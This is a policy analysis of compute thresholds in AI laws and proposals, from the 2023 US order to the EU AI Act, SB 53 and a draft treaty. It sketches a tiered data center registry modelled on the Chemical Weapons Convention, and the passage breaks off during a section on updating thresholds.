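President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first measure to put a compute threshold into effect, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies had to report to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP if the training data was mainly biological. Anyone who acquired or built a computing cluster with a top speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly that of 100,000 H100s, also had to report it.

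The order's biological threshold resembled the Convention's rule for PSF chemicals. Both set a lower threshold for a group that seemed more likely to contribute to weapons. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the order's general one, while the PSF threshold is less than seven times lower than the Convention's general one.

Companies had to describe their models' training, security measures and safety test results, but had to report little more about clusters than their location and total computing power. Even an OCPF declaration requires more, since it lists the site's main activities. The order made no provision for inspecting clusters.

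According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the order defined the models it covered in two complementary ways. One definition described dangerous capabilities in words. The other used compute figures, which applied until the Commerce Department chose its own.

In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that also collects U.S. chemical declarations, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. The rule kept the thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP for models and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for clusters, and it also covered activities planned for the next six months. In January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule, President Trump revoked the order on which it was based.

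A California bill from the same period, SB 1047, also failed. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Any model threshold has to define when a modified model becomes a new one. Under SB 1047, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have counted as a new model.

### Model thresholds that are now law

The European Union has two compute thresholds. European Commission guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that the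 model doesn't pose such risks despite exceeding the threshold. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

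The European and American thresholds differ by more than the nominal factor of ten because the laws count different kinds of compute. Most published estimates of training compute include only the final training run. California adds any later fine-tuning. The EU also adds the compute used to generate synthetic training data, so a model could reach 10²⁵ FLOP under European rules even if its main training run used well below that amount.

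None of these laws has a counterpart to the Convention's inspection threshold. The EU has two compute tiers, but the higher one adds duties for the provider without triggering routine inspections. California's second tier depends on revenue.

The number of models above the thresholds will probably grow quickly. Few companies had publicly disclosed crossing 10²⁶ FLOP when SB 53 became law, but an analysis cited on JD Supra projected about 30 models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Even 200 models would be far fewer than the 4,617 other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) on the OPCW's list.

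### Two proposals in Washington

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with sponsors from both parties, comes closer to a ladder like the Convention's. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it then sorts developers by money over the preceding three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
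|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Give a government-licensed assessor continuing access |

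Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a public registry of the developers that file. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model.

This separates registration from outside scrutiny better than any other law or bill covered here. But a company has to pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, so it wouldn't have to register or pay for an audit. If it kept the model for internal use, it wouldn't have to publish a report either. The registry lists developers, so a cloud company that rented out 200,000 chips but trained no models of its own would not appear on it.

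The bill's sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day. AI bills in general have moved slowly in the House. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 of them over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

The AI company Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill, which leaked in October 2026. Its threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), so it would cover more models than the FRONTIER Act. But it would regulate them less strictly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court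 before blocking a model. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Anthropic said it would revise the draft after criticism from AI safety advocates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). It announced a change to the wording on state laws but none to the threshold.

### Data centers report by the megawatt

Some laws and proposals already regulate data centers according to their power capacity. Since 2024, EU energy law has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report data such as energy and water use each year. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would cover data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents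 to a regulator.

A US bill by Representatives Barragán and Beyer would require operators of AI data centers larger than 50 megawatts to report their environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Another bill in Congress uses computing speed instead, defining a "covered data center" by a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, the figure from the 2023 order.

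If an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, the European threshold equals nearly 400 H100s and the 50-megawatt threshold about 38,000. Both are lower than the 100,000 in the 2023 order. A compute regulator could therefore get a useful list of addresses from an energy registry, but the registry couldn't show which sites train AI models, because a data center full of ordinary web servers may use just as much power.

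China registers AI by service, and companies must file details of public AI services that could influence opinion, regardless of how much compute went into them. Chinese policy circles have discussed compute thresholds, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 chips

The most detailed proposal for declared data centers is the November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would stop countries from developing such systems until they could do so safely. It has three model thresholds:

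- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government must report the run before it starts and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
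- For models that existed before the treaty, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

There is only one threshold for facilities. Any group of connected chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be at the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. They would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

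The draft combines declaration with inspection, so every declared facility must accept continuous monitoring. This could include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check that the results match. The methods could vary with the site's sensitivity and the likelihood that it is running AI.

A threshold this low would produce a very long list of sites, so the draft includes rules to reduce their number. It bars governments from spreading chips across so many locations that monitoring becomes impractical, and it lets the treaty's technical body order them to consolidate. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely. The OPCW has no comparable option, because companies can't run pesticide plants remotely.

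The draft relies on challenge inspections to find undeclared clusters, but these are weaker than the ones in the Convention it copies. Each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Convention doesn't let a country do this. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. To compensate, Scher and colleagues rely partly on the two countries' intelligence services and on protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

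One proposal includes an option for governments to declare data centers in stages. They would declare those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. The tiers would determine only the deadlines, and all the sites would eventually be monitored in the same way. A drawback is that owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them.

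### Other plans for declared data centers

Other recent verification proposals give less detail about size. Al Ramiah and colleagues quote a single cluster threshold, 10²⁰ FLOP/s. On its own, that would create one tier of facilities, with no higher threshold for inspection.

Baker and colleagues divide verification by task rather than by data center size. Negotiators of a treaty that used their methods would still have to decide how large a data center must be before its owner has to declare it, and whether the largest ones should get closer scrutiny.

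The UN Scientific Advisory Board's case for monitoring compute leaves the same decisions open. These proposals cover methods for checking a data center more thoroughly than criteria for choosing which data centers to check.

### The triggers compared

| Type | Law or proposal | Threshold | Who reports | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for mainly biological data | Developers | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
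| Model | US Commerce Department rule | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers | Quarterly reports | Proposed September 2024, not finalized before the order's revocation |
| Model | EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP; lighter duties from about 10²³ | Providers | Notice to the Commission, testing, incident reports | In force; duties since August 2025 |
| Model | California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers | Published reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
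| Model | New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers | Safety plans, incident reports | Signed; due to take effect January 2027 |
| Model | FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers, in three tiers | Reports, then registration and audits, then licensed assessors | Introduced July 2026 |
| Model | Anthropic's draft bill | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers | Outside evaluation | Leaked October 2026; revision promised |
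| Model | Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP; 10²⁴ (10²³ for further training of older models) | Governments | Approval and monitoring; prohibition | Research proposal |
| Facility | US order and Commerce rule | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Cluster owners | Reports on location and computing power | Order revoked; rule not finalized before then |
| Facility | EU energy rules | 500 kW | Operators | Yearly energy and water report | In force since 2024 |
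| Facility | UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 1 MW; 10 MW if for the owner's use only | Operators | Security duties, incident reports | Introduced November 2025 |
| Facility | Barragán–Beyer bill | 50 MW | Operators | Yearly environmental report | Proposed in the US House, 2026 |
| Facility | Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Governments | Continuous monitoring | Research proposal |

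### Why the numbers are so far apart

The lowest general model threshold in the draft treaty is a ten-thousandth of California's. The two facility thresholds based on computing speed differ by a factor of about 6,300. The thresholds differ mostly because they serve different purposes. California wants information from the few companies at the frontier and would gain little from reports on every university's model. Scher and colleagues want to stop the frontier from advancing, so they need a limit safely below the point where a model becomes dangerous.

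The main argument for a high threshold is that it spares small companies, academics and hobbyists without needing a special exemption, because training a leading model costs many millions of dollars. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that developers can estimate compute before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. The article recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve closer examination.

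David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the argument about small companies against Anthropic's draft. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This objection is fair if crossing the threshold brings audits and legal risk, but much weaker if a company only has to file a short form. That is one reason to keep registration separate from heavier duties.

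Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they argue for a low compute threshold because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores suddenly rose. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly right answers. Arithmetic is harmless, but the example shows that a new ability can appear at a five-thousandth of California's threshold.

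Scher and colleagues set the 10²⁴ FLOP ban slightly below the compute used to train strong models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. They expected models below that level to be safe with the training methods of the time, and they wanted a margin because better methods produce stronger models with the same compute. Between 50 and 100 models were already above the threshold. Many of these were free to download, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. They instead proposed a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training, to prevent large improvements to these models.

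The 10²² FLOP threshold is meant to keep hobbyists out of the system. A run of that size would take 16 H100s about a week, so few people would cross it by accident. Models of that size had also seemed innocuous so far.

The 16-chip limit follows from the other two numbers. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes an illegal run on undeclared chips impractical. Few individuals own that many. The limit is better explained than the 2023 order's 10²⁰ FLOP/s or the Convention's 200 tonnes, neither of which came with a published calculation. But the reasoning depends on the 10²⁴ figure, and Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses.

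The calculation also assumes that each small cluster works alone. If ten of them could efficiently train one model together, they would need about ten weeks instead of two years. The draft prohibits linking clusters in this way, but enforcing the ban would require finding them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

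## What would data center tiers built on the chemical model look like?

The Convention groups chemicals by identity before applying quantity thresholds, while facility thresholds for compute are based only on the amount. A registry that followed the chemical model more closely would need some fact about a data center that indicates how worrying it is, regardless of size. Owners would have to be able to declare this fact, and inspectors would need a way to detect false declarations.

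### Could anything play the part of a schedule?

Chip type is the easiest fact to declare. Owners know what they bought, and an inspector can compare serial numbers with sales records. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists the features that set AI chips apart, such as fast memory and dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices. These features distinguish AI sites from halls of ordinary web servers, but not from one another.

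The kind of AI chip a site uses mostly shows what the site does well. The H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China, has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, but it can match the H100 at some kinds of inference (running a finished model) because its memory is fast. A site full of H20s is therefore good for running models but poor for training them.

Chip type is also hard to confirm from outside. Globaia (2026) republished site estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers with satellite images and permits. Two of the sites have almost the same computing speed, about 32,000 H100-equivalents:

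| Site | Chips | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Zhangbei, China | 213,211 H20s | 169 MW |
| CoreWeave, Dalton, Georgia | 12,750 B300s | 28 MW |

If an owner declared H20s but installed B300s, a 169-megawatt site could hold about 195,000 H100-equivalents, six times the declared amount. The site's electricity use would look the same, so someone would have to inspect the chips in person.

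The links between chips look like a better marker. Thousands of chips training one model must exchange results constantly, and Scher and colleagues note that with 2025 methods, training needs much more bandwidth than inference. A regulator could put sites with slow links in a lower category. Operators can declare their network, and inspectors can check the cables and switches.

But the marker can change quickly. Pilz and colleagues estimate that upgrading an inadequate network costs roughly 10–20% as much as the whole system. For 10,000 H100s at 2025 prices, that is about $30–60 million, which a government or a large company could easily afford. A slow network is therefore a bit like a chemical plant that makes one product but could be refitted to make others. A slow network would be a more reliable marker if inspectors sealed or monitored the connections, and the draft treaty would let its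 technical body restrict bandwidth for this purpose.

How the chips are used is closest to what regulators want to know, but it is also the hardest fact to check. An operator can switch from inference to training without moving any equipment. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* notes that many clusters use AI-capable chips for work unrelated to AI. Training and inference can also overlap, since generating synthetic training data is technically inference, but the EU counts that compute towards the next model's training.

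Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check declared use, including devices that intercept traffic between chips, power sensors, and partial reruns of the declared work on trusted computers. They expect that operators could evade these technical methods until researchers improve them substantially. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start much sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

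A regulator can easily check an operator's record because it already has the records of late filings and unexplained chip purchases. But an operator can escape a bad record by forming a new company, and the operator may not be the one using the chips. For example, Epoch AI is confident that CoreWeave owns the chips in Dalton but only speculates that OpenAI uses them. A bad record therefore seems better suited to justifying an extra visit than to assigning a permanent category.

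None of these would work as a schedule, so most data centers would resemble other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). Network links could serve as a rough marker within that category, much as phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine (PSF) chemistry does for chemical plants. The closest equivalent to a scheduled chemical is probably a dangerous kind of training data. The 2023 US order treated biological data this way, but in a threshold for models, since the same data center can train on biological data one month and other data the next.

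### From chips to models

The size of a data center converts directly into training time. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a training run gets half of that in practice, then:

seconds needed = training FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 5 × 10¹⁴)

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| 100 | 231 days | 6 years | 63 years |
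| 1,000 | 23 days | 231 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 231 days |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate two years instead of four for 16 chips because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI defines it in 8-bit. A registry would have to choose one, because some chips speed up more than others when they use 8-bit arithmetic.

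The same formula can set a threshold. Suppose a regulator wants no unlisted site to be able to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in under two years. The limit would be about 3,200 H100-equivalents, compared with about 320 for a 10²⁵ FLOP model and 32 for a 10²⁴ FLOP model. The limit's usefulness depends on how well the model threshold is chosen, and the calculation assumes that each site works alone.

### How many sites would each threshold catch?

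Nobody has a complete list of AI data centers. Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites in late November 2026. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database includes 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, and the smallest in Globaia's September copy of the data has about 11,500 H100-equivalents, so the data provide almost no information about lower thresholds.

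Older data include smaller clusters but have bigger gaps. Pilz and colleagues found only 10–20% of global capacity as of early 2025. Their coverage ranged from 43% of Meta's chips to none of Apple's, and included less than 4% of the chips Google designs for itself. Companies have little reason to publicize their smaller clusters.

A rough estimate is still possible. The sites in the September copy total about 13.9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts coverage at 44% for that month, which implies a world total of about 32 million. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, so each tenfold cut in the threshold multiplies the number of sites by a roughly constant factor. The table applies that assumption to clusters between 16 and 1.5 million H100-equivalents, with factors of 3, 5 and 10.

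| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Sites, factor 3 | Sites, factor 5 | Sites, factor 10 | Share of compute covered, factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60 | 55 | 25 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 230 | 310 | 280 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 740 | 1,600 | 2,800 | 92% |
| 100 | 2,300 | 7,900 | 28,000 | 98% |

These are order-of-magnitude figures. Every count falls by about 40% if Epoch AI's true coverage is at one end of its confidence interval, and rises by about half if it is at the other. The estimate for 10,000 is the most stable because it barely changes with the factor, while the estimate for 100 is close to a guess.

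Two other sources give a partial check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* analyzes 470 systems that were each at least 1% as fast as the world's leading system when they started up. That cutoff rose from under 40 H100-equivalents in 2019 to about 2,000 in March 2025. If the 80–90% of capacity missing from the dataset was in systems of similar size, there were between 2,000 and 5,000 systems in total, which fits the middle column reasonably well. *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers of all kinds above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 75 H100s. Most of them presumably held few AI chips, so 28,000 AI sites above 100 H100-equivalents looks too high, even after three years of construction.

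A threshold of 100 would probably recreate the OCPF problem. In the middle case, lowering the threshold from 1,000 to 100 would add about 6,300 sites, more than the OPCW's OCPF list, but only 6% of the world's compute. Each added site would need at least six years to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model. The draft treaty's limit of 16 would bring the list to about 28,000 sites.

But which sites are relevant depends on the purpose of the rules. A site with 100 H100s is irrelevant to a regulator interested in models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a treaty that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same site could be used to train an illegal model in less than eight months.

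### An illustrative set of tiers

The scheme below is only an illustration, for a regulator mainly concerned with models of around 10²⁶ FLOP. The site numbers come from the middle case above.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Sites | What the owner declares | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Many thousands | Nothing for each site; chip sellers report their sales by buyer | None |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,250 | Once a year: owner, operator, address, number and type of chips, largest group of linked chips | Chip counts at 2% of sites a year, chosen at random |
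| 10,000 to 100,000 | 250 | Every quarter: also the network layout, power use, large customers and share of time spent on training | Full inspection every five years on average |
| Over 100,000 | 55 | Also planned expansions, and a log of large training runs | Full inspection every year |

Declaration starts at 1,000 and full inspection at 10,000. The gap between these thresholds would exempt about 80% of the listed sites from full inspection, whereas the OPCW's inspection threshold exempts less than 4% of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). The exempt sites hold only about 12% of the world's compute, and the largest of them would take most of a year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

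Any inspection threshold relies on the declarations it is supposed to help check, and the chip counts fix this weakness. Without the counts, an owner with 20,000 H100s could avoid inspection by declaring only 9,000.

A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 23 days, so a list of last year's activity, like the one used for other chemical production facilities, would come too late for the top tier. Owners of top-tier sites would therefore report expansions in advance. Inspectors could independently check these plans using Epoch AI's methods, since satellite images show new buildings and cooling equipment months before a site is finished.

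The inspection workload looks manageable. Suppose inspections took as long as their chemical counterparts did in 2024: 21 inspector days for an annual inspection in the top tier (as for Schedule 1), 18 for a full inspection in the tier below (Schedule 2), and 8 for a chip count (OCPF). The total would be about 2,250 inspector days a year, almost exactly what the OPCW used for industry inspections in 2024. Data centers might well take longer, because counting 100,000 chips is tedious and checking what they have been used for could require equipment that stays on site.

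### One operator, several sites

A chemical company that splits production between sites to stay below a threshold has to build and staff a second plant, whereas cloud companies already spread their chips over many locations.

Suppose a company has 12 sites with 900 H100-equivalents each. A registry that applies a threshold of 1,000 to each site would miss all 10,800. If the company could link the sites without losing speed, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven months.

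The tiers would depend heavily on how a site is defined. Pilz and colleagues considered counting chips by building, by campus, within a fixed distance, or with no distance limit, and chose the campus. They rejected the option with no limit because public sources almost never describe the connections between sites. A regulator could require that information. Epoch AI's current database groups buildings with a shared owner or operator, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not they are linked.

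The draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same task. It also bans owners from dividing clusters or rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring. Baker and colleagues go further, treating thousands of chips under one owner's control as a large cluster even if they are in many places.

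The illustrative scheme could also require any operator with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents across all its sites to file one list of site locations, however small each site is. This would catch the 12 sites with one extra form. An owner could avoid the rule by registering each site under a different company, so the regulator would need to know who ultimately controls them.

### Training across sites

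Adding up an owner's chips doesn't show whether those chips can train one model together. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models on chips at more than one campus, according to Pilz and colleagues. How widely training can be spread out is disputed. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which training across many scattered data centers loses very little efficiency. In that case, rules on AI development would have to cover small data centers too.

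The registry could treat linked sites as one. Two sites with 60,000 H100-equivalents each would separately fall in the second-highest tier, but an operator that trained a single model across them would have to declare 120,000 and accept annual inspections at both. Inspectors could check for this at the larger sites by examining outside connections and traffic records. Dozens of small sites that exchange data only occasionally would be much harder to check. A size threshold therefore depends heavily on training across many small sites remaining inefficient, which is why the draft treaty restricts research on it.

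### Rented capacity

A chemical plant's operator normally knows what the plant makes. In a data center, one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may decide what runs on them. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival AI developer, as its user. According to a 2025 entry in Epoch AI's cluster data, Oracle would lease a planned site in Abilene, Texas, and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI.

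The owner of the chips seems best placed to file the declaration, because it knows how many there are and can let an inspector in. But its declaration won't show how many chips a customer rents elsewhere. If a developer rents 4,000 H100s from each of three cloud companies, none of the three would know that it has 12,000. In the illustrative scheme, each cloud company would therefore report any customer renting more than 1,000 H100-equivalents from it, and the regulator would add up each customer's chips across companies.

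This part of the registry would probably meet the most resistance. Epoch AI finds that how a site is divided among customers is often secret, even when its location and size are well known. This part would also create a problem for an international registry, because customers can rent chips in another country. The state that inspects the building might have no authority over the company that trains the model.

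### Choosing which sites to check

The top tier needs no selection, since inspectors would visit every site. For the 250 or so sites below it, a registry could use a score like the OPCW's A15 but with different factors. For example:

score = size × links × mismatch × time

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Size | H100-equivalents divided by 10,000 |
| Links | 3 if more than half the chips are in one linked group, otherwise 1 |
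| Mismatch | 3 if the declaration conflicts with power use, sales records or satellite images, otherwise 1 |
| Time | Years since the last inspection, up to 5; new sites count as 5 |

A site with 50,000 linked H100-equivalents, accurate records and an inspection last year scores 5 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 15. A new site with 12,000 H100-equivalents and slow links, whose power use is too high for the chips it declared, scores 1.2 × 1 × 3 × 5 = 18. The smaller site scores slightly higher, which seems right because its unexplained power use should be investigated.

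The score deliberately leaves out declared use, because operators with something to hide would declare "inference only" if that lowered their chance of an inspection. Operators could also misreport links, but this is a smaller problem, and inspectors can check the links.

The mismatch factor needs a wide margin of error. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its visible cooling equipment, and its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. A small discrepancy should prompt a phone call, and only a large one should change the score.

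Unlike the A15 score, a data center score need not mark down the largest sites, because a bigger data center can generally do everything a smaller one can.

### Two countries with most of the sites

According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, and China had about 15%. These shares come from the older data, which has 10–20% coverage, and the Chinese figures are especially uncertain. But they are good enough to show that the OPCW's rules for spreading inspections would work badly for data centers.

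Suppose that the 300 or so sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents were divided in the same proportions, and that the remaining 10% were in 15 countries with two sites each. The table applies the Convention's yearly cap and the OPCW's geographical weights.

| | United States | China | 15 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 225 | 45 | 30 |
| Sites inspectors could visit in a year | 14 | 5 | 30 |
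| Share of sites | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Share of geographical weight | 22% | 11% | 67% |

Inspectors could visit every site in the smaller countries each year but only 6% of those in the United States. The geographical half of the lottery would give two-thirds of its weight to countries with a tenth of the sites. Inspectors could not visit every top-tier site annually, because the United States would probably have around 40 such sites and a limit of 14 visits.

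A registry would therefore need to drop the cap for the largest sites and distribute the other inspections by compute. This would be hard to negotiate, because the United States would receive about three-quarters of all inspections and might object much as China and India did at the OPCW. If the United States and China instead agreed to 20 inspections each, inspectors would visit 9% of American sites and 44% of Chinese ones, which China could reasonably call unfair.

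The thresholds would also affect the United States and China differently. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger has a capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of that of Colossus 2. If Horinger is among China's largest data centers, the highest tier would be almost entirely American. China might find such a tier easy to accept, while the United States would probably push for a lower threshold that covered more Chinese sites.

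### What could go wrong

An inspector at a chemical plant can look for a substance that should not be there. A prohibited training run is harder to detect, because the operator can delete or encrypt the files it leaves, and the chips look the same afterwards. Until the technical methods that Baker and colleagues describe are ready, an inspection could confirm how many chips a site has and how they are connected, but it would reveal little about their recent use, so the scheme would be a weak test of compliance.

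Computing speed is also a poor measure of how much harm a site could do with a finished model. By the registry's measure, the Alibaba site in Zhangbei has about 32,000 H100-equivalents, but on tasks where an H20 keeps up with an H100, it could do the work of more than 200,000 H100s. Pilz and colleagues recommend using memory bandwidth to measure inference capacity. A registry could record both measures, but it would need a second set of thresholds, and nobody knows how much inference capacity is dangerous.

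Companies and governments might object that the registry would give spies and saboteurs a list of targets. This objection is less convincing for locations, since Epoch AI already publishes the addresses of many of the largest sites. It is serious for customer lists, network layouts, and military and intelligence data centers. The draft treaty would allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, but governments could then put their most worrying projects there.

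I expect the most damaging failure would be an undeclared site. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in under eight months, while a declared site 100 times larger might be used all year just to answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for at least ten such clusters.

A registry helps a little with this. Once registration is compulsory, an unlisted cluster is a violation in itself, so inspectors don't have to prove what ran on it. Regulators could also compare the chips manufacturers have sold with the chips owners have declared.

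But that comparison works only if the unlisted remainder is small. In the middle case, clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents legally hold about 2.6 million in total, so 100,000 missing chips would not stand out. Lowering the threshold to 100 would reduce the remainder to about 800,000, still eight times the number missing, and would add thousands of sites to the list. Sales reports from a few chip companies would narrow the gap at much lower cost, so the illustrative scheme requires them for the smallest buyers. Scher and colleagues also consider sales records and whistleblowers useful for international checks on clusters as small as 16 H100s, whereas satellite images become unreliable at around 1,000.

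## How can thresholds be kept up to date as technology changes?

The Convention has had a procedure for updating its schedules of chemicals and its thresholds since it came into force in 1997. Governments first used it to change the schedules in 2019, after an unlisted nerve agent killed someone in England, and the change took 20 months. AI chips and training methods improve a great deal in 20 months, so a compute registry would need a faster procedure.

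### How members can change the Convention

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention is extremely hard to pass. Under Article XV, at least a third of the members must support holding a special conference. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment, with none voting against it. Every government that voted for it must also ratify it.

A simplified procedure exists for technical and administrative changes to the annexes. All changes to the schedules go through it. Changes to the thresholds can too, because the thresholds are in the Verification Annex, but only if they are purely technical or administrative. It has five steps:

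1. A State Party sends a proposal to the Director-General, who circulates it.
2. The Director-General evaluates its consequences within 60 days.
3. The Executive Council recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
4. Members have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another period.

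This adds up to about 360 days, because the Director-General's 60 days run at the same time as the Council's 90.

A single objection sends the decision to the next session of the Conference, which can still adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The Conference also decides whether the proposal was really technical, which could be a problem for thresholds. If a government proposed halving the 200-tonne threshold for OCPFs, others could argue that adding so many sites was a political choice.

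### The first change to the schedules

In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents reportedly developed by Soviet scientists decades earlier. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June killed one person. Using the agent as a weapon was already illegal, because the Convention's ban depends on a chemical's purpose, not on whether it is listed. But none of the Convention's schedules included the agent.

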